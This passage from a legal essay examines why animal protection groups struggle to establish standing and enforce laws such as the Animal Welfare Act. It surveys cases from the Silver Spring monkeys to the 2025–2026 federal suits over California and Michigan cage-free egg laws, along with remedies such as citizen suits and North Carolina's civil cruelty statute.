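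The groups lost under that test in March 2023, in *Farm Sanctuary v. United States Department of Agriculture*, the ruling on downed pigs. They had spent money on investigations, public records requests, petitions and articles, which they described as doing the oversight that Congress had assigned to the USDA. Wolford ruled that they had chosen to spend this money, and that the department had not added to their burden because it had carried on as before. She also found that they had not shown that the department's inaction increased the number of downed pigs, rather than failing to reduce it. Even if the groups had standing, she ruled, the 2002 law did not require a separate investigation of every species.

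The second suit challenged a 2019 USDA rule that changed how pigs are inspected before slaughter. The rule lets slaughterhouses join a new system in which their own employees sort the pigs before federal inspectors see them. The employees separate pigs that look healthy from pigs that look ill, and remove some. Inspectors then look at every healthy-looking pig at rest but need only watch 5 to 10% of them moving, and a government vet examines the pigs that look ill. The rule also removed the limit on the speed of the slaughter line. The USDA had tested the system in five slaughterhouses and reported that inspectors there spent more time checking humane handling.

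In December 2023, Wolford ruled in *Farm Sanctuary v. United States Department of Agriculture* that the groups had standing this time. The department had made a change, extending a five-plant trial to the whole industry, and the groups had been working on the problem before it did. Animal Outlook had investigated one of the five plants in 2015, and the ALDF had campaigned against the trial since 2017. In her view, the rule made existing programmes more expensive, whereas in the downed-pigs case the groups had started new ones.

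As Wolford pointed out, the government had not answered this argument, so it was not a very secure basis for standing. The groups lost on the merits because she held that federal inspectors still examined every pig, as the statute required.

They appealed, arguing that the change increased the risk of severe disease outbreaks (Courthouse News, 2025, *Animal rights groups challenge USDA pig slaughter rules at Second Circuit*). But on 16 April 2026, the Second Circuit held that none of the three remaining groups had shown that the rule was likely to harm it (Konnath, 2026, *2nd Circ. Says Animal Groups Can't Challenge Swine Rule*). The court's reason, according to quotations from the ruling in a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman, was that all the alleged injuries involved either "voluntary expenditures to advocate against policies" in the rule or money that the groups would divert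 to rescuing affected pigs.

The two courts agreed about what the groups had done. Wolford asked whether the department's action had made their established work harder, and thought it had. The appeals judges asked whether the groups had to spend the money. Under their test, it matters little that a campaign began before the rule, because the group could still have stopped campaigning. Their test also removes an oddity in Wolford's distinction, which made an agency that never obeyed Congress safer from suit than one that changed its policy.

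The treatment of rescue work is more debatable. Taking in a sick pig is a service, so it is more like HOME's counselling than a press release. But a tenant goes to HOME for help after a landlord lies, and HOME can show that demand for its service has risen. A pig can't ask for help, so a group that rescues more pigs will always seem to have chosen to. A shelter that takes in animals from the police or the public might have a better claim, since it could count the animals brought to it.

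Wolford did not rule on the groups' second theory. Some of their members worried about the safety of pork from the new system, and in *Baur* the Second Circuit had accepted a greater risk of disease from meat as an injury. The government called the members' fears too speculative, but such a claim would at least involve harm that the injured person had not chosen.

### Cocoa and child labour

Groups that act for human victims face the same rule. A 1930 law bans imports made with forced labour, including forced child labour, and lets anyone who suspects such an import report it to the customs service. Starting in February 2020, the group International Rights Advocates petitioned the service to block cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire. It sent photographs, recordings and statements from current and former child workers, who described doing hazardous work with machetes and spraying pesticides without protective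 equipment. The US Department of Labor had reported forced child labour in the country's cocoa industry for years.

Customs opened an investigation and met the group several times. Nearly three years after the first petition, it replied that the evidence was out of date. The group answered that the evidence was old only because Customs had done nothing with it, and sent more from a trip in September 2022. It sued after six months without a reply. On appeal, the government's lawyer said the investigation was still pending but "not active right now".

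In June 2026 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, held that the group had no standing. Stoll accepted that the group had spent money on investigations, meetings and petitions, but called the costs voluntary and self-inflicted, even those from after Customs told the group that its earlier evidence was out of date. The group also argued that Customs had taken away one of its few legal tools against forced labour. Stoll said that the group had raised this argument too late and that the argument would have failed anyway. A right to petition an agency does not by itself mean that the petitioner is injured when the agency fails to act.

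The children in this case are legal persons with concrete injuries, but that did not help the group, because the court required an injury to the group itself. Similarly, the Second Circuit (2024) denied standing to organisations that support LGBTQ people. They had argued that their advocacy became more expensive after the federal health department announced it would stop enforcing a ban on discrimination by grant recipients. So animal groups don't lose these cases merely because their clients are animals. Still, a human victim can in principle sue for herself, if a statute allows it and she can reach an American court.

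Stoll indicated that the outcome might have been different if the group had said that it or its members made ethical chocolate and lost sales to companies using cheaper cocoa, or that they had paid for ethical certificates that weak enforcement made less valuable. This suggests that an animal case could also be brought by a farmer who pays more to treat her pigs well and loses sales when the USDA lets competitors treat theirs worse. She would still have to prove the loss, and she may care less about the pigs than the groups do, but a court would readily recognize lost sales as an injury.

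### Should spending count?

Courts apply the rule mainly because the injury requirement would otherwise stop almost nobody from suing. A group decides how to spend its own budget, so if money spent on opposing a policy counted as an injury, the Sierra Club could have established standing in its 1972 case by printing a leaflet about the ski resort. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court refused to let Congress give everybody a right to sue the government, and it would be strange if a group could get the same right by starting a campaign.

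The groups reply that their costs are real and that the government's failures caused them. In the downed-pigs case, they said they had been "forced" to investigate because the USDA would not. But all of these groups exist to fight mistreatment of animals, so they would presumably have spent the money on other work against it, and nobody else had a claim on that money. HOME's case was different because the company's lies had undermined a service that people were relying on.

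A better reply is that the line between services and advocacy is hard to draw and easy to manipulate. HOME itself investigated discrimination and sent testers to the landlord it later sued. After 2024, a careful group might set up an advice line for people who report cruelty, log the calls, and claim an injury when they increase. It would be no more expert or affected than a group that spent the same money on investigations. But courts could answer that a rule with some artificial results is still better than no rule.

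Denying an advocacy group standing may leave no one able to sue. In *Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court said that it had long rejected the argument "if not us, who?", and that some issues belong to Congress and the President even if no one can take them to court. This is often only a theoretical problem for laws that protect people, because there is usually a regulated company or an injured customer who could sue. But the *Farm Sanctuary* cases give little reason to expect a better plaintiff for laws that protect pigs in slaughterhouses.

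### Information that the law requires

The second kind of injury is easier to define. One of HOME's testers in *Havens*, a black woman named Sylvia Coleman, did not intend to rent an apartment. The Court still let her sue because the Fair Housing Act gave everyone a right not to be given false information about whether housing was available, and violating that statutory right was itself an injury.

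The Supreme Court applied a similar idea to the government in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobbying organisation, was a "political committee", which by law must keep records and disclose information about its finances. The commission decided that it wasn't. The voters could sue because, if they were right about the law, the statute entitled them to information they were not getting. They could do so even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

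Courts have since developed a two-part test. The plaintiff must lack information that it interprets a statute as requiring someone to disclose. The lack of that information must also cause the type of harm that Congress wanted disclosure to prevent. Both parts depend on a statute, and most animal protection laws contain few provisions on disclosure.

PETA once based a claim on the First Amendment instead of a statute. The amendment protects people who want to receive speech as well as people who want to speak, and PETA argued that this gave it a right to hear from monkeys in a federal laboratory. It sought live audio and video of them. The claim failed. Even when the speakers are human, the right to listen has not usually included a right to make the government broadcast from inside its own buildings.

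Groups can establish standing much more easily when a statute requires an agency to publish records that already exist. In February 2017 the USDA took down thousands of AWA inspection reports and related documents from its website. The ALDF and other groups had used these records to find bad facilities and campaign against them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to post records that people frequently request, and in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. USDA* (2019) the Ninth Circuit held that losing this access was an injury. It also held that a judge could order the department to put records back online. The groups did not have to show that they had seen an animal or changed their budgets.

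At the end of that year, Congress required APHIS, the USDA agency that inspects laboratories and zoos, to keep a searchable public database of AWA inspection reports with no redactions except signatures. If APHIS stopped publishing the reports now, a group that uses them could very probably sue.

### Inspections that find less

The next dispute was about what the reports contain. The AWA requires APHIS to inspect every research laboratory at least once a year. In 2018 APHIS asked for comments on relying more on private accreditation programmes, including one run by the non-profit AAALAC. Laboratories pay AAALAC for accreditation, and most of its money comes from organisations that do animal research. Commenters on all sides wanted APHIS to keep full responsibility for inspections, and in May 2018 APHIS announced that it would not set criteria for using such programmes to decide how often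 it inspects.

In February 2019, APHIS changed its inspection practice without telling the public. It instructed inspectors to check only the animals, the facilities or the records at AAALAC-accredited laboratories, rotating from year to year, and counted this as the annual inspection. Inspectors had to switch to a full inspection if they found enough violations. An internal email read, "We are using a low-key approach. There will be no stakeholder announcement." The government said it wanted to use limited resources efficiently. Rise for Animals and the ALDF, which later challenged the policy, alleged that accredited laboratories had a higher rate of violations than others. The groups had learned of the policy only from documents that the USDA released after they sued under FOIA.

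In *Rise for Animals v. Washington*, the groups claimed an informational injury. The AWA requires inspections to find out whether a laboratory is breaking the rules, and the groups read this as requiring inspectors to look for every violation. The database law requires APHIS to publish reports of all the violations its officials observe. The groups argued that inspectors who see only part of a laboratory must miss some violations, so the published reports leave out information that the public should have.

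In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit found this reading of the law implausible. The database law requires APHIS to publish its reports but doesn't specify what they must contain. The groups were getting every existing report and wanted more thorough ones. Even if the AWA required full inspections, the duty to inspect was in a different provision from the duty to publish, and only the duty to publish gave the groups a right to information.

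The court relied partly on two D.C. Circuit decisions. In *Feld*, an animal group said it lacked information from a permit application that the circus should have filed. In *Friends of Animals v. Jewell* (2016), a group had asked the Interior Department to list two kinds of tortoise as endangered or threatened. The department missed a twelve-month deadline for its findings, but the group could not claim an informational injury, because the deadline governed when to make the findings and the duty to publish them arose only afterwards. Wolford had reached a similar result on downed pigs. The groups there said that if the USDA wrote a report on pigs for Congress, they could get it through FOIA. But FOIA does not require an agency to create records, and Congress had asked for the report to help the Secretary decide whether to make rules.

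The groups in *Rise for Animals* compared themselves to the voters in *Akins*, because in both cases an agency's earlier legal decision meant that the public got less information later. The Fourth Circuit answered that *Akins* was about whether a widely shared lack of information could be a concrete injury, and did not decide when a statute creates a right to information. That seems a little too quick, since the Supreme Court did say that the statute entitled the voters to AIPAC's information *on their view of the law*. But the cases do differ, because if AIPAC was a political committee, the statute itself specified what it had to disclose, whereas even if APHIS must inspect the whole of a laboratory, what it then has to publish depends on what its inspectors see. The words "observed by USDA officials" in the database law are especially awkward for the groups, because inspectors can't observe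 violations in rooms they don't enter.

If other courts follow the decision, an advocacy group could sue APHIS for withholding a report of a sick monkey, but it could not use this theory to challenge a policy of checking on the monkeys less often. Congress could change that by specifying what an inspection report must cover, such as the condition of every group of animals in the laboratory each year. An advocacy group that received a report without those details could then claim that it lacked information the statute required, which is much closer to the voters' claim in *Akins*.

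## What stops a plaintiff who has standing

A visitor who has seen a monkey in a bare cage and plans to return may well satisfy the injury rule. But she can't sue the zoo under the AWA, and to sue the USDA instead, she has to find a decision by the department that a court is allowed to review.

### The Silver Spring monkeys

In the summer of 1981 Alex Pacheco, a student who had founded PETA, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. Edward Taub, who ran it, was studying whether monkeys could learn to use a limb after its nerves had been cut, hoping to help stroke patients. Taub gave Pacheco the keys. Pacheco concluded that the monkeys were not getting enough food and water, clean surroundings or proper veterinary care, and he brought in other researchers on several nights to check his impressions. In September the police seized all seventeen monkeys.

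A county judge convicted Taub on six counts of cruelty. On appeal, a jury convicted him on one. In 1983 Maryland's highest court reversed that conviction, holding that the state's cruelty law did not apply to medical research under a federal programme.

Meanwhile PETA, the International Primate Protection League and several individuals had sued, for themselves and as the monkeys' next friends. They wanted a court to make them the monkeys' guardians and to keep the laboratory from getting the animals back. In the Fourth Circuit's *International Primate Protection League v. Institute for Behavioral Research* (1986), Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson gave two separate reasons for dismissing the case.

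One reason was that the plaintiffs had no injury. They had helped pay for the monkeys' upkeep after the seizure, but voluntarily, and they had come to know the animals mainly through the litigation. Wilkinson added that even if the laboratory obeyed every rule, the plaintiffs would not be able to see the monkeys there.

Wilkinson's other reason, which would have defeated even Pacheco's most distressed colleague, was that the AWA contains no private right of action. Such a right lets private parties, and not only officials, sue those who break a statute. Courts sometimes infer one where the statute does not state it, but Wilkinson thought Congress had meant to leave enforcement to the Secretary of Agriculture. Congress had given the Secretary power to inspect and fine laboratories, and had given an "aggrieved facility" the right to challenge his orders in court. It had also protected scientists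 from the Secretary. A 1970 House report stated that "the research scientist still holds the key to the laboratory door", and the Secretary could not regulate the design of experiments or take away a suffering animal that a laboratory still needed for its research.

Wilkinson also worried about private suits because judges and juries know little about biomedical research, their verdicts might conflict, and the threat of damages could deter people from whole lines of work. These are good reasons to be wary of damages claims, but they count for less against a request to keep fifteen surviving monkeys away from one laboratory. The point about expertise also assumes that the expert agency will act. In 1982 a federal judge in Washington had dismissed a suit to make the USDA enforce the AWA against Taub, calling the officials' enforcement powers "wholly discretionary".

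So the state could not punish Taub because his research was federal, the federal officials did not have to enforce their own rules, and nobody else was allowed to. A bill introduced in Congress in 1986 would have let any person sue to make officials enforce the AWA, but it lapsed when Congress adjourned. The litigation over the surviving monkeys went on for years. In a later filing, the U.S. Department of Justice claimed to be looking after the monkeys' interests as well, warning that more delay would hold up research meant to help stroke patients and prolong the pain of two of the monkeys.

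### Twelve thousand calves

State courts do not have to follow Article III, so they could be more generous to animal groups than federal courts are. California's cruelty laws looked promising because one makes it a crime to confine an animal without an "adequate exercise area". The ALDF sued the owners of a ranch that raised about 12,000 calves at a time for dairies. It alleged that the owners kept calves for up to 60 days in crates too small to turn around or lie down in naturally.

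In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Mendes* (2008), the California Court of Appeal accepted these allegations for the purposes of the appeal and still dismissed the case. The ALDF argued that the legislature had implicitly given a right to sue to groups with a long record of protecting animals, which it called the "natural torchbearers" of the cruelty laws. The court considered only what the legislature had intended. Since 1905 California has let people form humane societies with some of the powers of the police. A society needs official endorsement, and its proposed officers must have training. The court thought a legislature that had "deputized" these societies so carefully could hardly have meant to let every other animal group enforce the same laws in civil court.

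The judges also pointed out that anyone may swear to a magistrate that cruelty is going on in a particular building, and the magistrate must then issue a warrant to search it. This addresses the problem of closed buildings better than anything in the AWA. But the ALDF had wanted an order to change the crates, and a search only starts a criminal case, which a prosecutor still decides whether to pursue.

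Two buyers of dairy products had joined the suit, saying they had assumed that California dairies treated their calves lawfully and would not have bought the milk otherwise. The court called this "moral injury", which was not enough because the state's unfair-competition law has, since 2004, required a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the milk was as good as any other. The buyers might have had a case if the seller had made a claim about how the calves lived.

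The ALDF later tried a taxpayer suit. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. California Exposition and State Fairs* (2015), taxpayers alleged that the state fair was wasting public money by exhibiting pregnant pigs in violation of the cruelty laws. California lets taxpayers sue over illegal public spending, but the court would not let them use that right to avoid *Mendes*.

### Suing the agency instead

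When a statute gives no right to sue the person mistreating the animal, a plaintiff can still try to sue the responsible agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA covers only final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. It also excludes decisions that the law leaves to the agency's discretion.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case on discretion, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the states from using drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused. The prisoners obviously had enough at stake to satisfy the injury rule, but the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where to spend its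 money and which cases it is likely to win, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those decisions. It also thought that an agency that does nothing is usually not using government power against anyone's liberty or property, so courts have less to protect people from. It compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act, and the Court left open whether the presumption would still apply if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. But the AWA mostly provides that the Secretary "may" punish a violation, so a visitor who complains that the USDA has not fined the roadside zoo is in much the same position as the prisoners.

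Jurnove avoided this problem by challenging the primate regulation itself, which was plainly a final decision. Plaintiffs who object to something less formal have more trouble. When the USDA abandoned its draft policy on primates, the trial court held that there was no final decision to review, according to animallaw.info. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but its opinion no longer has force. The policy of lighter inspections in *Rise for Animals* did not count as final either, even though inspectors were already following it. Complete inaction is even harder to challenge, as PETA found in its case about birds.

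### Licences that renewed themselves

Challenging exhibitors' licences seemed to offer a way past *Heckler*, because granting a licence is a definite act and the AWA's wording is mandatory ("shall" rather than "may"). The Act forbids the Secretary to issue a licence until the exhibitor has shown that its facilities meet the standards. But under the rules then in force, the USDA renewed a licence every year if the holder paid a fee, reported its animals and certified that it was complying. An exhibitor could get its renewal soon after an inspector had found serious violations.

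In 2012 the department renewed the licence of the Miami Seaquarium, which held an orca called Lolita from 1970 until she died there in August 2023. The ALDF and others said that her tank was too small and that she had too little shade and no other orca for company. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. USDA* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld the renewal. It held that Congress had set a condition for *issuing* a licence but had not clearly addressed renewal, so it deferred to the department's reading. The department could start proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence if the Seaquarium was breaking the rules, but it did not have to.

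The distinction between issuing and renewing a license is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the condition. A zoo that had to prove its cages were adequate in its first year could then renew its license for decades without proving it again. But requiring a full inspection for each renewal would have given a small inspectorate much more work, and Congress had given the department another way to deal with violators.

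*Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Perdue* (2017) was about the Cricket Hollow Zoo in Iowa, where inspectors had repeatedly found violations. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the renewal scheme was lawful in general, but it sent the matter back for the department to explain how it could rationally rely on the zoo's own certificate of compliance when it had reason to think the certificate was false. That was a limited win for the visitors, some of whom did better in a separate suit under the Endangered Species Act, which let them sue the zoo's owners directly over its tigers and lemurs.

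In 2020 the USDA abolished automatic renewal, so a licence now lasts three years and the holder must pass an inspection to get another. A dissatisfied visitor therefore has a new decision to challenge every three years, and the Act's condition on issuing licences clearly applies to it. The challenge to Yellowstone Bear World's licence may show how useful that is. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the kind of judicial deference to agencies that helped the department in these cases. But if a zoo passes its inspection and lets conditions deteriorate the following month, what happens is again up to the department.

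### What the officials do

How much these obstacles matter depends on how well officials enforce the law. In fiscal year 2024, APHIS took roughly one enforcement action for every 84 licensees and registrants. Nearly two thirds of the results were official warnings, and penalties averaged about $60 per business regulated under the AWA.

Critics have long complained about the size of the fines. In 2014 the department's inspector general reported that APHIS had cut penalties for research laboratories by an average of 86% from the maximum the law allowed. *Carte Blanche For Cruelty*, an older law review note, faults the courts for rarely giving plaintiffs a hearing and the department for regulations that would be inadequate even if plaintiffs could enforce them. The totals don't show how many violations were corrected because of a warning. But a business that expects a warning, followed perhaps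 by a modest fine, has little financial reason to spend much on better cages.

The Supreme Court may have weakened the fines further in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine a man for securities fraud before its own in-house judge, because he had a right to a jury. The USDA also imposes its fines through in-house judges. The AWA lets the Secretary set the fine, and courts only review or collect it, so if zoos and laboratories have the same right to a jury, Congress would probably have to provide a new procedure.

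It is far from clear that they do. The Court relied on the similarity between the commission's case and an ordinary fraud lawsuit, which juries have decided for centuries. The common law had no claim for keeping a macaque alone. The Court also did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that let a federal agency fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules, and the AWA's standards look more like those rules. *Jarkesy* also does not directly affect the power to suspend or revoke a licence. Still, a business facing a fine now has one more argument for refusing to settle, and a department with few lawyers may prefer to send a warning.

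Officials can enforce animal protection laws effectively when they choose to, as they did against Envigo, which bred dogs for laboratories in Cumberland, Virginia. From the summer of 2021, USDA inspectors recorded dozens of violations there, including unexplained puppy deaths and nursing mothers left without food. The USDA did not suspend the company's licence. In May 2022 the Justice Department sent in agents with a search warrant, who eventually seized 446 dogs in acute distress, and it asked a court for an injunction. Within two months the company had agreed to stop breeding dogs at the site and to give up about 4,000 beagles for adoption.

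In 2024 two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to conspiracies to violate the AWA and the Clean Water Act. They agreed to pay more than $35 million, including what the Justice Department called the largest fine ever in an AWA case. No private plaintiff could have got this result under the AWA. Visitors could not enter the site, and the government did not have to show that the dogs' condition had upset anyone. But the government already had the powers it used here during the earlier period of about ten months when inspectors were recording violations and the dogs were still at the site.

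### Do the rules favour the regulated?

Animal lawyers often say these rules are lopsided. If the USDA had required laboratories to house monkeys in groups, any laboratory could have asked a court to strike down the rule, because it would have cost the laboratory money. The department decided against the rule, and the monkeys could not challenge that decision in court. Similarly, a zoo can appeal a fine, but a visitor cannot. An agency that expects lawsuits from only one side has a reason to favor that side when it writes its rules.

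When the USDA refused its petition for better standards for laboratory primates, the New England Anti-Vivisection Society had to explain in its complaint how the refusal harmed the society itself (NEAVS, 2020). It said it would have to spend more on educating the public and on training the department's inspectors to recognise a monkey in distress. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on the abortion pill, a court would very probably call those costs voluntary.

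The imbalance has a respectable defence, most of which appears in *Heckler*. A fine or a ban uses state force against someone, and that person ought to be able to ask a judge whether it is legal. A person who wants the state to be harder on somebody else can go to Congress. This works tolerably well when the people a law protects can vote, but less well for monkeys, who depend on people caring enough to vote on their behalf.

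A plaintiff with standing can challenge a rule for being too weak. Jurnove did, though he eventually lost. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that *Heckler* does not stop courts from reviewing an agency's refusal to make rules, and it required the USDA to explain why it would not tighten its rules on devices that hurt horses' legs. But these cases need a plaintiff who has been injured herself, and for most animals there is no such person.

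In 2025 and 2026 the federal government tested the other half of the complaint, that opponents of animal protection can easily get into court. California bans the sale of eggs from hens kept in close confinement, even if the farm is in another state. The Justice Department sued California in July 2025, arguing that the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970 overrides the ban by forbidding states to add their own standards for the "quality" or "condition" of eggs. It sued Michigan over a similar law in January 2026. The department blamed both laws for high egg prices, though bird flu had killed millions of laying hens.

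Nine animal groups and an association of California egg farmers joined the California case as defendants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*. Several of the groups then asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the United States had no standing. They included the ALDF and Farm Sanctuary, and courts had used the same argument against both for years.

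The challenge to the federal government's standing succeeded at first. In March 2026 Judge Mark Scarsi of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held in *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (2026) that the government had not shown an injury. It had not claimed to buy or sell eggs, so it was "not the target" of California's law, and Scarsi applied the same sentence from *Lujan* that makes standing harder for a zoo visitor to establish. He considered higher prices for the public too general a grievance to support standing. The government mainly argued that California had injured its sovereignty by keeping a law that conflicts with a federal one. Scarsi replied that if the state law does conflict, it is already void, and a void law does not injure the United States merely by being on the books. He thought that otherwise an administration could challenge any state law it disliked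 in court.

The government has a decent answer in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where the Supreme Court decided a federal challenge to a state immigration law without suggesting that the government lacked standing. In another case, the Justice Department has complained that Scarsi did not mention that decision. Michigan and California could reply that Arizona's law interfered with the federal government's own work at the border, whereas their laws apply to people who sell eggs.

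Scarsi had let the government amend its complaint, and it did so in April. On 2 October 2026 the California court refused to dismiss the amended complaint (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). But the court found "substantial ground for difference of opinion" on standing and allowed California to seek an immediate appeal, which the Ninth Circuit may decline to hear.

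Five days later Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the Michigan suit. Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026) quotes her ruling that neither the existence of the state law nor its enforcement, "without more", injured the government's own enforcement of the federal egg law. CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* reports that the state's attorney general called the case a "thinly veiled attempt" to shift blame for grocery prices. The case may continue, since Konnath (2026) reports that Beckering gave the government leave to amend. Two federal trial courts therefore reached opposite results in one week on nearly the same claim, though the complaints may have been worded differently.

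Other opponents of these laws have failed in the same way. The National Law Review's *Michigan Argues for Dismissal of DOJ Lawsuit Challenging Cage-Free Egg Law* (2026) reports that Michigan's own motion to dismiss cited earlier suits by other states against California's egg rules, all of which courts had dismissed for lack of an injury. The standing rule therefore favours the people a law directly regulates, usually the animals' owners in the case of an animal protection law, rather than everyone who wants less protection for animals.

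Courts do hear those people's cases. Pork producers challenged California's Proposition 12, which covers pigs and calves as well as hens, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Capital Press' *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules* (2025) reports that the Court upheld the law in 2023. Although the producers lost, the justices considered whether the law was valid, and few of the animal groups' cases have got that far.

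The animal groups were heard in the California egg case because they were on the defending side, where a party ordinarily does not have to prove an injury. Groups like these can therefore help keep a strong rule in force once voters or legislators have passed it. If California repealed its egg law, they would again need to find a plaintiff with standing.

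## Laws that name someone to enforce for the animal

Some legislatures have specified who may act when someone breaks an animal protection law. These provisions range from letting anyone sue to letting a volunteer take part in a criminal case that a prosecutor has already brought. How much each has achieved depends largely on whether the person it names can start a case and which animals it covers.

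### Suing a zoo directly

Anyone suing under the Endangered Species Act's citizen suit provision must first give the government and the alleged violator 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the violation. Visitors to Iowa's Cricket Hollow Zoo used the provision to sue its owners after complaining to regulators, the county sheriff and other officials without getting the result they wanted.

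The zoo kept about 300 animals. Its owners, Pamela and Tom Sellner, were the only full-time workers, took no pay and also ran a 70-cow dairy farm. Visitors in 2012 and 2013 noticed an overpowering smell of manure, a lemur living alone, and tigers with only a bowling ball to play with. To win, the visitors and the ALDF had to prove that the zoo had "taken" the lemurs and tigers by harassing or harming them.

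The Sellners argued that their AWA licence protected them. A federal regulation defines harassment as disturbing an animal enough to significantly disrupt its normal behaviour, but it exempts generally accepted methods of keeping captive animals if those methods meet the AWA's minimum standards. In *Kuehl v. Sellner* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that a zoo that fails those standards cannot use the exemption, and that the exemption covers only harassment, not other kinds of taking.

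The visitors could therefore hold the zoo to the AWA's rules, although the AWA itself gives them no right to sue. The rules the zoo had broken included the regulation on primates' psychological well-being that Jurnove had attacked as too weak. This zoo's vet, who was supposed to direct its plan for the lemurs, testified that enriching their surroundings was not part of his role. Peter Klopfer, a lemur researcher at Duke University, testified that isolated lemurs have raised levels of noradrenaline, which predict disease and early death. Lemurs also communicate by scent, and he compared keeping them in a smelly cage to keeping people in a room with constant amplified white noise. The trial judge found that the zoo had harassed the lemurs and harmed its tigers, four of which had died without a vet examining them for their illnesses.

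The visitors still had to show an injury. They had not been back since 2013 and gave no date for returning, but they lived within a few hours of the zoo, most had been more than once, and all said they would return if conditions improved. The court found this enough to distinguish them from the women in *Lujan*. The Sellners also objected that the visitors had gone to the zoo looking for violations. The court compared the visitors to the testers in *Havens* and held that they were injured by the violation rather than by their search for it. This is more generous to plaintiffs than the reasoning of Judge Wald, who stressed in 1998 that Jurnove did not go to the Game Farm to investigate its primates.

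The victory covered only the lemurs and tigers. The trial judge let the Sellners choose, within limits, where those animals went, and they sent the lemurs to another small zoo that inspectors had cited. The visitors preferred a sanctuary in Florida, but it had no USDA licence. Judge Richard Goldberg, who concurred in the result, thought the trial judge had needlessly restricted his own choices by requiring a licence, because a licence shows only that a facility is supposed to meet minimum standards.

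The visitors asked for $239,979 in fees and costs and got nothing. Courts ordinarily award fees to people who successfully enforce a law of this kind, but the judges thought the visitors wanted to use a fee award to close the zoo, and they objected to turning the Act into "a weapon to close small, privately owned zoos". Their worry is understandable, since the Sellners plainly could not pay. But zoos that cannot afford a vet usually cannot pay the other side's legal fees. If courts refuse fees because the owners are poor, only groups with money to spare can bring these cases.

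PETA had more success against Tri-State Zoological Park in Maryland, in a case about two lemurs, five tigers and a lion. According to animallaw.info, the trial judge ended the zoo's ownership of the surviving big cats and permanently barred it from owning any endangered or threatened species. PETA (2021) put its award of fees and costs at $114,605. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the result in an unpublished decision, *PETA v. Tri-State Zoological Park* (2021). The panel included Judge Wilkinson, who had dismissed the suit over the Silver Spring monkeys 35 years earlier. Unlike in that suit, Congress had given the plaintiff permission to sue.

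In the Tri-State case, PETA sued without a visitor as a co-plaintiff. It based its standing on what it had spent on complaints to agencies, publicity and monitoring, which left it less to spend on campaigns against other zoos. The zoo answered that PETA had simply chosen a target, spent money and sued. The judges rejected that argument in 2021, but the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the abortion pill made it much stronger, so PETA would now be wise to include a visitor as a plaintiff.

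### Why Congress cannot simply let everyone sue

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court largely closed off the argument, still available after *Lujan*, that Congress had more freedom to authorize suits against private companies than against the government. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A federal statute let consumers sue over careless reporting. The company had sent other businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case. By five votes to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files. The majority thought the others had not been harmed, because their files had stayed in the company's database.

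Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress may create a new legal duty and let people sue to enforce it, but a federal court can hear only a plaintiff who has suffered a concrete harm. The harm must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to reputation. He imagined a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of a federal law. Congress could let the neighbour sue in federal court, but not somebody in Hawaii whom the pollution never affected, even if the statute expressly included her.

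A visitor who has seen the lonely lemur would have standing, like the neighbour in Maine, but someone who has only read about it would be in the same position as the plaintiff in Hawaii. Adding a citizen suit provision to the AWA would therefore let visitors to roadside zoos sue the owner instead of the USDA. It would do much less for animals in laboratories or breeding centres that are closed to the public.

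Congress might have more success letting private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any penalty. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers do this against someone who has defrauded the United States. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower has standing because the government has assigned him part of its claim. Under a similar animal law, a laboratory technician could sue without saying that the condition of the lab's monkeys upset her. But in 2023 three justices questioned whether the Constitution allows private people to represent the United States in this way, so courts might strike down such a law.

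### Anyone may sue in North Carolina

State courts can drop the injury rule if their own constitutions allow it. North Carolina has let any person or organisation sue to stop animal cruelty since 1969. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Civil Remedy for Protection of Animals* does not require the plaintiff to own the animal or have any other stake in it. She has to prove cruelty, defined as causing or permitting "unjustifiable physical pain, suffering, or death", to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Because the remedy is an injunction, she will usually also need evidence that the cruelty would continue.

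The remedies suit the purpose well. Early in the case, the judge can let the plaintiff care for the animal or take custody of it. The plaintiff may then hire a vet but may not have the animal put down unless the owner agrees or the court orders it. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can transfer ownership, limit how many animals the defendant may keep, and make the defendant pay for the care the plaintiff provided. The federal judges in Jurnove's case could not have done as much for Barney, the chimpanzee at the Game Farm, because the only question before them was whether a regulation was lawful.

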